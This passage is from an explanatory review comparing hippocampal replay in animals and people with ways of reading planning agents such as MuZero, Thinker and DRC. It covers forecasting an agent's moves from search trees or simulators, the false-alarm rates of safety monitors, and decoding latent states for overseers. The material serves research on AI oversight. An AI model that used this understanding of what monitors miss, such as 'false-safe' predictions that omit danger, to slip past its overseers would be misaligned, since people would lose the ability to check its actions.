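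The clearest evidence that replay can serve both planning and memory comes from people. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded participants' brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields this activity produces outside the head. Participants earned points in two imaginary worlds, each with two paths. Each path showed three pictures in a fixed order and then gave between 0 and 9 points. The number of points changed gradually over time, so participants had to keep track of it.

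Each world also had two starting screens, with different symbols that led to the same two paths. If the same screen appeared again, a participant could repeat a choice that had led to a high reward. If the other screen appeared, the participant had to work out which of its symbols led to the path with the high reward. Planning was therefore more useful when the starting screen changed.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the brain's response to each picture. They looked for times when the responses to successive pictures on a path recurred in order, about 70 milliseconds apart. Before a choice, this forward replay was stronger when the starting screen had changed (p = 0.0004). The increase was similar for the path the participant chose and the one they rejected. Replay was a sign that a participant was considering the options, but an observer could not have used it to predict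 which one they would take.

The researchers found backward replay, with steps of about 40 milliseconds, after participants learned how many points they had won. Backward replay of the off-screen world was stronger when participants had visited that world less often in recent trials (p = 0.014). When this replay was strong just before a switch to that world, the next choice followed the estimated values of the paths more closely. Wimmer and colleagues interpret this replay as a way of preserving memories that might otherwise fade.

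These results show that the same person can replay paths for different purposes a few seconds apart, but they do not establish that rats do the same. MEG cannot record individual place cells, and the replay measure summarises activity over several seconds instead of identifying one path at one moment. Participants also made only one choice per trial and did not have to think through each picture on the path, so the replay may have been more a habit than a necessary part of planning.

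### What replay might be for

Neuroscientists have proposed three main functions for replay while an animal is awake. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find support for roles in both memory and decision-making, so more than one of these accounts could be true. But the accounts make different predictions about a path replayed before a choice.

| Proposed function | Which paths the animal should replay | What should change afterwards |
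|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Options for the coming choice, usually including the one it takes | The coming choice |
| Preserving memories | Important places, and places it has not visited lately | How well it remembers them later |
| Updating stored values | Paths that would improve its future choices if it re-evaluated them | Its preferences at the places concerned |

The idea of updating stored values comes from a 2018 theory by Mattar and Daw, which Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, explain and extend. In the theory, an animal stores a value for each action and uses replay to correct these values. It gives priority to the replay that would most increase its future reward. The priority is the product of two quantities. Need is how often the animal expects to visit the place in question. Gain is how much better it would choose there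 after the update:

gain = Σₐ Q_new(a) · [π_new(a) − π_old(a)]

Here Q_new(a) is the value of action a after the update, and π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities that the animal chooses it before and after. Suppose a rat at a fork takes the left arm 70 per cent of the time because that arm used to hold a reward. The left arm is now worth 0 and the right arm 3. If replaying the left arm would reduce the chance of choosing it to 10 per cent, the gain is 0 × (0.1 − 0.7) + 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.8. If the rat expects to reach the fork twice more, the need is 2 and the priority is 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. The stored value of the right arm is already correct, so replaying it would change nothing and has a gain of zero. The rat should therefore replay the left arm and then usually go right.

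Antonov and colleagues use this theory to explain a 2020 experiment in which Eldar and colleagues found that some people tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and were then less likely to make those moves again. Antonov and colleagues attribute the tendency to forgetting. People refresh their memory of good moves by making them, but their estimates of bad moves drift towards the average, so the bad moves begin to look better than they are. Replay can correct this if the person still remembers where each move leads, but otherwise it can make the estimates worse.

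The results from the eight-arm maze are harder to reconcile with the theory. The rats stopped favouring the old goal long before they stopped replaying it, and replaying that arm did not make them less likely to visit it. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay probably did not make the value updates that drove the rats' choices. They leave open the possibility that replay updated values that were only one of several influences on those choices.

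*Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025) reports that when one end of a new track offered a larger reward than the other, reverse replay at that end rose from about 0.002 to 0.012 events a second. Reverse replay runs backwards along a path, and an animal might use it to credit the places that led to a reward. But evidence that reward affects replay does not settle whether animals use it this way. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) explains effects of reward with a model that stores no values. In this model, rewards and punishments leave stronger memories, which are easier to reactivate.

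Recordings outside the hippocampus have not yet resolved the ambiguity. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) examined joint activity in the hippocampus and the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. It suggests that this joint replay might reinforce values the animal has already learned, but also allows that the animal might be replaying the paths it is most likely to take next or has taken most often.

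### Interrupting ripples

These experiments are correlational, so they cannot show whether a replay affects what an animal does. To test for an effect, researchers use closed-loop stimulation, in which a computer detects the start of a ripple and triggers a pulse that cuts it short. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats and impaired their learning of a spatial task. Other researchers have impaired spatial memory by disrupting ripples in the rest periods after training. In 2019, Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues prolonged ripples instead, and the rats' memory improved.

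These experiments don't show what ripples contribute to learning. Gillespie and colleagues note that a rat without ripples might learn poorly either because it cannot evaluate its options, as the planning account implies, or because it cannot store an accurate map to use for planning at another time, perhaps during theta sweeps. They also point out that the awake experiments involve animals that are still learning, whereas questions about intention often concern animals that already know the task.

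Since the pulse usually stops a ripple whatever path it contains, a more specific experiment would block only the replays of one arm in the eight-arm maze. If those replays help the rat choose a route, its next choice should change. If they preserve memories, the next choice might stay the same while the rat gradually forgets that arm. If they update values, the rat should be slower to adjust its preference when the reward there changes.

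### From a decoded path to an intention

With suitable controls, a decoded path is good evidence of which places the rat's hippocampus represented. How well it predicts the rat's next choice depends on how often the rat replays the same path before going somewhere else. Suppose an observer gives each of a maze's eight arms a 12.5 per cent chance of being visited next, then decodes a path to the third arm. If the rat replays that path twice as often before visiting the third arm as before visiting any other, the third arm's chance rises to about 22 per cent. It stays at 12.5 per cent if the rat replays the path equally often whichever arm it visits next, however accurate the decoder is.

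The observer also needs to beat a forecast made without brain data. Once Gillespie and colleagues' rats had found a goal, a prediction that they would return to the last rewarded arm would have been right far more often than chance. A prediction based on the most frequently replayed arm would often have picked the previous goal instead of the current one. In the open arena, where the start and destination kept changing, decoded paths were more informative, though still unreliable for a single trip.

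A decoded path also does not show whether the rat is remembering, planning or doing something else. In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022), Comrie, Frank and Kay argue that the hippocampus generates many alternatives to present experience, some of which are not tied to a past or future event. They note that researchers do not know whether the brain treats a replayed path as belonging to the past. An observer can tell that the rat is representing a place other than where it is, but has to infer why from the circumstances.

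The information that distinguishes a chosen path may lie partly outside the hippocampus. In 2019, Shin, Tang and colleagues found that hippocampal replay before a choice did not predict which way a rat would go. However, activity in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, was more closely coordinated when the rat replayed the path it was about to take than when it replayed the alternative. This difference appeared only after the rats had fully learned the task, and Gillespie and colleagues suspect that the coordination reflects good performance without causing it. Even so, recording both regions would have given an observer a clue to the choice that the decoded path alone did not provide.

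## Sokoban agents that search: predicting the next five moves

A researcher who decodes a path from a rat's hippocampus still has to infer whether the rat was planning. There is less to infer with some computer programs, because engineers wrote the planning procedure and can record every future the program simulates. Chung and colleagues used two such programs, and two with no built-in world model, to make the first direct comparison between reading an agent's inner state and running the agent in a separate simulator. The inner state is everything the agent computes to choose its next move.

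The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. In the version Bush and colleagues describe, the player moves one square at a time on an 8 × 8 grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to look several moves ahead.

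### How MuZero searches

MuZero is a DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced for board games and video games. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current situation, each branch is a possible move, and each branch leads to the latent state that the world model predicts after that move. The program grows the tree through repeated simulations:

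1. An encoder turns recent observations into a latent state, which becomes the root.
2. From the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a move it has not tried.
3. The world model predicts the reward and the next latent state for that move. Another network then estimates the value of the new state and gives each possible next move a prior, which is a first guess at how likely the search is to favour it.
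4. The program adds the predicted rewards along the path to the new value estimate. It uses the total to update the average value of every move on the path, and raises each move's visit count by one.
5. After a fixed number of simulations, the program makes a real move, chosen according to the visit counts at the root.

The score in step 2 combines the three quantities:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

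Here Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is its visit count, and N is the total visit count for all moves from that point. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, so the search keeps returning to rarely tried moves, which may turn out better than they look.

Suppose MuZero has run 100 simulations from a Sokoban position with three possible moves, and 70 began with the first move, 20 with the second and 10 with the third. The values and priors are invented for the example.

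| Move | Visits | Average value | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 70 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Left | 20 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Right | 10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

If the search stops after 100 simulations, "up" is the favourite by a wide margin. A 101st simulation would try "left", even though "up" has the higher average value, because the program has examined "left" much less. An overseer can see that MuZero considered all three moves and how much it searched each one.

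MuZero sometimes makes a move other than the one its search visited most. In the simplest version of the rule, it picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits, so in this example it goes up 70 per cent of the time. For training on Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised each visit count to the power 1/T before computing the probabilities, and lowered T from 1 to 0.25 as training went on. At T = 0.25, the same counts make "up" more than 99 per cent likely. An overseer predicting MuZero's moves therefore needs to know T as well as the search tree.

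The overseer can forecast several moves by starting at the root and following the most visited branch at each step. Fewer simulations support the later moves. If about 70 per cent of the simulations stay on the most visited branch at each step, then out of 100 simulations, 70 support the first move and only about 17 support the fifth.

### Four agents and their next five moves

Chung and colleagues ran MuZero with 100 simulations for each move. Their second agent, Thinker (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), learns its own way of searching. In the original design, it takes 19 imagined steps before every real one. At each step it chooses which move to imagine and whether to return to the current position and start another rollout. Rollouts can be at most five moves deep. Thinker also learns how to weigh the results, and the trained agent used both visit counts and predicted returns to pick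 its real moves.

The other two agents have no built-in world model. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC, which runs its network several times before each move and behaves as if it plans. IMPALA, a simpler agent, does not behave as if it plans.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a predictor, a separate neural network that received the current board, the move the agent had just chosen and the agent's inner state. As a baseline, they trained another version that did not receive the inner state. They used up to 50,000 transitions, or single steps of recorded play, for training and tested the predictors on new levels.

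| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited rollout | Large |
| Thinker | All rollouts | Large |
| DRC | The activity of its memory units | Moderate |
| IMPALA | The last layer of its image-processing network | Very small |

A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. There are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves in four directions, so guessing would almost never succeed. With MuZero's most visited rollout, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy on each move would be about 83 and 97 per cent, respectively.

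The 40 per cent is an achievement, since that predictor had only the board, the latest move and what it had learned from the agent's past behaviour. But such forecasts may fail in unfamiliar environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from behavioural data alone, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

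The improvement to 87 per cent is impressive because MuZero had not yet chosen any of the five moves. It discards its search tree after each move and searches again from the new position, so the predictor had to forecast the results of the next five searches from a single one. The high accuracy suggests that successive searches usually agreed in this game.

Correctly predicting a Sokoban agent's next five moves from its most visited rollout doesn't show that the search discovered the route. MuZero's prior comes from a network that has learned from many earlier searches, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with almost no search. In an easy Sokoban position, the most visited rollout may simply follow the prior. An overseer could check how much the search tree adds by comparing its forecast with one that takes the highest-prior move at every step.

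DRC can have a plan despite its smaller improvement. In 2025, Bush and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four-agent comparison, fitted linear probes to a DRC agent's memory to predict each of its next ten actions. The probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The same agent does represent which squares it will cross and where it will push the boxes, but it apparently doesn't store the plan as a timed list of actions. If it has planned several paths, a probe can't easily tell which one it will follow first.

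Search trees are easier to read than DRC's memory, but a tree with hundreds of branches is still hard for a person to follow. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer questions about a recorded tree from its visit counts, value estimates and information about risk. When the tree doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer, the system extends the search. The added branches help in judging whether a move was good, but they played no part in the decision, so an overseer asking about the agent's intentions would want to keep them separate from the original ones.

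### The blue tile

An overseer often cares more about one particular outcome than about the exact sequence of moves, so Chung and colleagues added a blue tile to the Sokoban levels and trained predictors of whether the agent would step on it within five moves. They scored the predictors by F1, which is high only if a predictor catches most of the events and is usually right when it predicts one.

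The inner states of MuZero and Thinker again made the predictions much better. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve them, even though DRC's had helped to predict its moves. Chung and colleagues think these two agents ignored the tile because it was irrelevant to solving the puzzle. MuZero and Thinker could not ignore it so easily, because their world models learned to reproduce raw pixels, and leaving out the tile would have caused a visible error in the predicted images.

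This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The predictors received the current board along with the inner state, so their input included the blue square. A predictor that decoded DRC's route from the inner state could in principle have checked whether the route crossed that square. With 50,000 examples or fewer, the predictors evidently did not learn to combine the route with the board. An engineer who knew how DRC stored its route could write that check by hand.

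The result also depends on how the researchers built their version of MuZero. In the original MuZero, latent states only have to support predictions of rewards, values and moves, so they might leave out the tile, just as the delivery robot's latent states might not distinguish tulips from lawn.

A similar problem arises for software agents that use websites. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) defines a "false-safe future" as a believable prediction that omits evidence of danger and so supports going ahead when the agent should ask first or stop. For example, a model might correctly predict that clicking a button will lead to a confirmation page, but leave out the line stating that the subscription renews every year.

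### Running the agent in a simulator

For the simulator approach, Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model of Sokoban and ran DRC and IMPALA inside it. They gave the predictor the resulting rollouts instead of the agent's inner state. With a perfect simulator, the proportion of rollouts in which the agent stepped on the blue tile would approach the true probability as the number of rollouts grew.

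This worked very well with an accurate simulator. Forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were better than those that used the inner states of MuZero and Thinker. One reason may be that the simulated agent makes a new decision at every step, as the real one does, so the rollout includes any changes of plan. The blue tile also causes no difficulty if the simulated board includes it, even if the agent ignores it.

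The researchers then made the world models worse in three ways: using a smaller network, making the game unpredictable by sometimes replacing the agent's move with no move, and hiding the player's position. Move predictions generally worsened more with the simulator approach than with reading the inner states of MuZero and Thinker. Results for the blue tile were more mixed. Chung and colleagues explain that MuZero and Thinker choose their moves using the imperfect model and can adapt to its mistakes during training. If the model misplaces a box, the agent may act on the same mistake, so the rollout still predicts the action. DRC and IMPALA learned in the real game, so a simulator that misplaces a box puts them in a situation they would not have faced and may prompt a different move.

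These experiments vary both the agent and the method, so it is hard to tell which method would suit a given agent. An overseer with access to MuZero could use either method, but simulating five of MuZero's moves would take five complete searches of 100 simulations each for every rollout.

Engineers have since tried the simulator approach on robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot inside a video-generation model. Given a starting image and the policy's chosen movements, the model generates the images that the robot's four cameras would record next. The policy reacts to these images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. Compared with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were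 too low.

The team also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it didn't first remove a pair of scissors. Both problems recurred when the team set up the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a simulator can expose some dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the team selected these examples and does not report how often a predicted danger failed to appear in reality. The simulator also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, particularly when the robot was handling something small.

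A better simulator gives better forecasts. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two learned models on eight robot policies, each started from the same 300 situations. The stronger model's predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the weaker model's by 8.3. The weaker model's errors were largest for the best policies, and it underestimated the top three by 12 to 18 points. The correct rates came from a conventional physics simulator, so the errors on a real robot could be larger.

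Both robot projects mainly tested overall success rates, whereas the Sokoban predictors had to predict particular moves. A simulator could wrongly predict failure in 30 episodes and success in another 30 and still predict the overall success rate correctly, but in all 60 episodes it would mislead an overseer deciding whether to stop the robot.

### How many alarms would be real

Even accurate forecasts can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and a monitor predicts 90 per cent of these events but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless steps. Over 100,000 steps there are 100 dangerous events, and the monitor catches 90. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 steps, so less than 2 per cent of its 5,085 alarms are real.

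Catching all 100 events would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 47 per cent of all alarms would be real.

Current monitors may be some way from that rate. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a world model to warn when an agent built on a language model is heading for trouble. On one set of security tests, it raised false alarms in 9.8 per cent of harmless cases. Without the training stage in which the world model learns to predict before it learns about risk, the rate rose to 92 per cent. With a 9.8 per cent false alarm rate and the same 90 per cent detection rate, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 in the example above would be real. The false alarm rate could be lower in everyday use, because test cases are often chosen to be difficult.

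The F1 scores from the blue-tile experiment do not settle this question for Sokoban either, because F1 depends on how common the event is in the test data. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a predictor could have a good F1 score for a tile the agent often crosses and a poor one for a tile it almost never crosses.

One remedy is to act only after alarms on two consecutive steps. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, detection would fall to 81 per cent, and about a quarter of alarms would be real. In practice, neighbouring steps look alike and a predictor is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Waiting also uses up one of the few moves in which the overseer can intervene. Another remedy is to make the response less disruptive, since an overseer might accept 50 false alarms for each real one if an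 alarm only slows the agent down, but not if it shuts the agent off.

The overseer could also pass the forecast to the agent, or to a program that approves its actions, but this may not make the agent safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), predictions were sometimes unreliable, and reliable ones did not always change what the agent did. Giving predictions more influence over the decision did not necessarily improve safety.

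### A new search before every move

Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's inner state to recording an animal's neural activity, and running the agent in a simulator to putting the animal in an artificial world. But a program like MuZero is easier to read than an animal's brain. The overseer knows when the agent is planning, because the search runs before each move, and doesn't need a shuffle test to show that a rollout is more than noise. The visit counts also show which option the search favored. In contrast, when a rat in the eight-arm maze replayed a path to the old goal, researchers could not tell whether it was considering that arm or just refreshing a memory.

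The overseer also knows that the search affects the next move, since the program picks that move from the visit counts. The tree only forecasts the moves after that, because MuZero searches again at every step, whereas a rat may or may not reconsider its route on the way to a well. If the next 100 simulations reach further and find a trap, MuZero may drop the rest of the favourite rollout from its plan.

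Agents that search at every step can still keep to a plan. In one Sokoban game shown by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, Thinker produces four rollouts that push different boxes towards targets, then follows the third for its next five real moves. But an overseer should not rely on agents doing this. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which examines when an agent can trust its world model, distinguishes a planner that chooses once from one that replans after every observation, and does not assume that an agent will carry out a short imagined plan.

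## MuZero in Go and Atari: turning imagined states back into pictures

A MuZero search tree lists moves, visit counts and values. An overseer who knows the rules of Sokoban can play the moves through and see where the boxes would end up, but MuZero may have predicted something different. Its predictions are in the latent states along each branch, which the overseer would have to decode. How much a decoder can recover depends on what MuZero learned to keep in those states.

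### What MuZero learns to predict

MuZero's search uses three neural networks. The representation network is the encoder, the dynamics network is the world model, and the prediction network supplies the values and priors.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three networks together on recorded games. Each training example starts at some moment t in a recording. The representation network encodes the observations up to t. The dynamics network then works through the next five moves the agent really made, one at a time, without receiving any new observation. At each step k, the training procedure compares the predictions with what happened:

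loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(Gₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here rᵏ, vᵏ and pᵏ are the predicted reward, value and move probabilities, and each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The value target G is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the reward from the next several moves plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The policy target π is the share of visits that each move received when the agent searched from that position. The last term discourages large network weights.

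This loss doesn't depend on what the board or screen looks like. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the latent states don't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. MuZero still played chess, shogi and Go as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in.

### Two scenes, one latent state

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model can leave out so much and still be good for planning. A planner uses a model to compute updates of this form, called Bellman updates:

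T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

In this formula, π is a policy, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that action leads to, v is a function that gives each state a number, and γ is a factor that shrinks later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, in every state, even if the models differ in every other way.

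Suppose the delivery robot is on the gravel path with four steps to go, and a person is standing on the lawn, either to the left or to the right. None of the robot's rewards depend on the person. With γ set to 1, a step forward gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with a value of 7, so the update is −1 + 7 = 6 wherever the person stands. A model that uses one latent state for both scenes also gives 6. This model is value equivalent to one that tracks the person, and it is simpler.

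A decoder attached to the simpler model receives the same latent state whether the person is on the left or the right, so it produces the same picture. If the engineers trained it to minimise squared error, the ideal output is the average of the scenes, with a half-transparent person on each side of the path. If the person had stood on the left in 95 per cent of the training images, the picture would always show an almost solid figure on the left, even when the person was on the right. A more powerful decoder would not help, because the latent state doesn't contain information about which side the person is on.

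Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. If the engineers penalised the robot for passing close to people, the two scenes would have different values and the model would have to distinguish them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats the freedom to leave things out as an advantage, because conventional models may represent aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task. For an overseer, this freedom is a drawback whenever the engineers' rewards leave out something the overseer cares about.

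Value equivalence allows a network to discard details that are irrelevant to reward, but doesn't force it to. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found that the latent states of an agent trained to drive a car out of a valley preserved most of the information about the car's position and speed, although no term in the loss required this. But position and speed both affect the value, so this doesn't show whether MuZero also keeps irrelevant details.

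### Pictures from five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15 × 15 board) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The training procedure imagined five steps ahead, as in the original MuZero, and the researchers added two terms to the loss:

total loss = MuZero loss + λ_d · decoder loss + λ_c · consistency loss

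The decoder loss compares the decoded picture with the real observation, at the starting position and after each imagined step. The consistency loss pulls each imagined latent state towards the one the encoder computes from the real observation at that step. For the board games, the researchers set λ_d to 1 and λ_c to 0, so they used no consistency loss. For Atari, where the pictures are more complex, they set λ_d to 25 and λ_c to 1.

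They also trained a version of each agent without the decoder loss, to see whether the decoder changed how well MuZero played.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

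A rating of 1,089 against 1,000 corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of games, but this probably doesn't mean the decoder makes MuZero better at Go. When Guei and colleagues retrained the Go agent with eight combinations of λ_d and λ_c, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the difference in the table is well within the variation between agents.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in Sokoban, a small version of Ms. Pacman and three tasks with simulated bodies. The agents' final performance hardly changed, though they started to improve sooner in four of the five tasks and the model became somewhat more accurate. *UniZero* (2024), which describes a successor to MuZero, reports that a decoder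 made almost no difference in Pong or in a memory task, and leaves it out as unnecessary for making decisions. These results suggest that an engineer who wants a readable agent can add a decoder without giving up much performance.

Guei and colleagues first decoded latent states that came directly from real observations. In positions typical of the end of training, the decoder placed the stones correctly and got the outlines in the Atari pictures mostly right. But it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. It did worse on positions from the start of training, when the agent played very differently. It drew blurry stones where there were none and left out some of the bricks in Breakout.

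Guei and colleagues then decoded imagined states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The Go and Gomoku boards stayed readable for several steps and were blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. The researchers also compared whole games with their decoded versions. In the board games, the decoded positions broadly followed the real game even when the model had imagined every position after the first. In Atari, the decoded pictures stayed close to the real game only when the model started again from a real observation five steps earlier, which is also how far it looked ahead in training.

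Guei and colleagues relate the difference between the games to how complex the pictures are. Value equivalence may contribute too. Almost any stone on a Go board can affect who wins, so a model that predicts the winner well has to keep track of most of the board. The score display on the Atari screens, like the person on the lawn, has no effect on later rewards. Its digits blurred after imagined steps in all three games. But the balls and ghosts, which matter a great deal, blurred too, so small size and frequent change may be enough to explain the blurring.

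The ball missing from the Breakout pictures shows that an object can influence the agent without appearing in the decoded picture. An agent that averages 359 points must have some information about where the ball is. The decoder could leave the ball out with little increase in error, because a ball of, say, eight pixels is less than a thousandth of a 96 × 96 picture. To check for this information, an engineer could fit a probe that predicts only the ball's position.

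### Good moves from inaccurate rollouts

Guei and colleagues also decoded the branches of a Gomoku search tree. The boards decoded from legal positions were clear. But MuZero doesn't have the rules, so below the root its search can try illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won. The boards decoded from the resulting positions were blurred, which gives an overseer a rough sign that the model has reached an unfamiliar position.

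In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Someone looking only at the last board might have thought MuZero predicted a win for White. In such cases, the predicted values generally stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended. An overseer should therefore read the decoded boards together with the values.

MuZero can choose good moves despite these errors partly because its search averages many values. Suppose the value estimates for four imagined positions are wrong by +0.30, −0.25, +0.20 and −0.15. The typical error is more than 0.2, but the average of the four is only 0.025 too high. If all four estimates were 0.2 too high, averaging would not help.

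Guei and colleagues tested how much averaging helps by comparing the average predicted value along sequences of imagined positions with the average for the real positions. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave a much smaller error than using a single value. In Pong, the errors stayed within limits, but averaging did little to reduce them, which suggests that they mostly went in the same direction.

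More search can also make an agent play worse. The Go and Gomoku agents played better with more simulations per move, and the Pong agent played equally well with any number. The Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents played worse once the number reached the thousands, possibly because errors from deep in the tree outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead.

Averaging improves the estimate that MuZero uses to choose a move, but it doesn't correct the individual rollouts. An overseer who decodes one rollout may therefore see a future that is wrong in important ways, even though the move is good.

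### Plans the agent rarely tries

MuZero's learned model is least accurate for plans that differ from the agent's usual behaviour. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions from a given starting state with the total the agent would really have received.

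The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with sequence length, even for the agents' usual behaviour. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors. This makes sense because the model learned from games the agent had played, which contained few unlikely actions.

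He et al. also used models saved at different points in training to evaluate policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent was using when that model was saved. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the researchers looked only five steps ahead.

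In a further experiment, He and colleagues removed the prior that guides MuZero's search towards familiar moves. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended more on the model itself. This unguided search did much worse in the pole task than the same search with a perfect model, and it failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. They conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate.

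This is a problem for an overseer, who most wants to understand the plans an agent rarely makes. Suppose the delivery robot has nearly always used gravel paths and now considers a short cut across a neighbour's frozen pond. Its model may predict an uneventful crossing because the robot has hardly any experience of ice. The decoder may add errors of its own, since Guei et al.'s decoder also did worse in unfamiliar positions. He et al. caution that their results may not apply to agents trained with extra losses, so a decoder or consistency loss might reduce the problem, but the test would have to be repeated on such agents to find out.

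The moves in an unusual rollout may be more informative than the decoded pictures, because an agent that plans with a mistaken model also acts on its mistakes, as in Sokoban. An overseer with an accurate simulator could run those moves and see where they lead. Visit counts are also useful, because MuZero's search gives few visits to a move with a low prior unless its predicted value is high. An unusual move with many visits therefore deserves attention even if the pictures are unclear.

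### Training the decoder with the agent or afterwards

When engineers train a decoder together with the agent, as Guei and colleagues did, the decoder's errors also change the encoder and the dynamics network. The latent states then tend to keep the information needed to reconstruct the picture. In the garden example, the two scenes would need different latent states because the person appears in a different place in each. Chung and colleagues gave a similar reason why their version of MuZero had to represent the blue tile in Sokoban.

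Such a decoder shows what the retrained agent represents, which may be more than the agent would have represented without the decoder. As with a probe, a clear picture of the person is not evidence that the robot took the person into account.

Guei and colleagues trained their decoder to produce the real future observation from an imagined state. If the model regularly made the same mistake, the decoder could learn to correct it, and the picture would then be more accurate than the prediction the agent based its decision on.

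Fitting a decoder to a frozen network after training does not change the agent. If the decoder can locate the person in held-out scenes better than a suitable baseline, the agent had kept that information without being trained with a decoder. A failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, the decoder may be too weak, or the imagined states may differ too much from the states used to fit the decoder.

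*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes a failure that seems to be of the last kind. It introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from much less play. The researchers froze two trained versions, one with a consistency loss and one without, and fitted a decoder to each. Both decoders reconstructed the current screen well, so the agents had kept much of the picture even though they weren't trained to reconstruct it. But the decoder for the agent without the consistency loss could not produce recognisable pictures from imagined states. The researchers concluded that those states had drifted away from the ones the encoder produces. They could have checked whether the imagined states still contained the information by fitting another decoder directly to them.

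Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, apply the earlier check for telling a decoding error from a model error, which is to decode the encoding of the real scene as well. Their agent isn't a version of MuZero, but it also plans with latent states, and they fitted decoders to its frozen world model. For each step they display three pictures:

1. the real scene
2. the picture decoded from the encoding of the real scene
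3. the picture decoded from the imagined state

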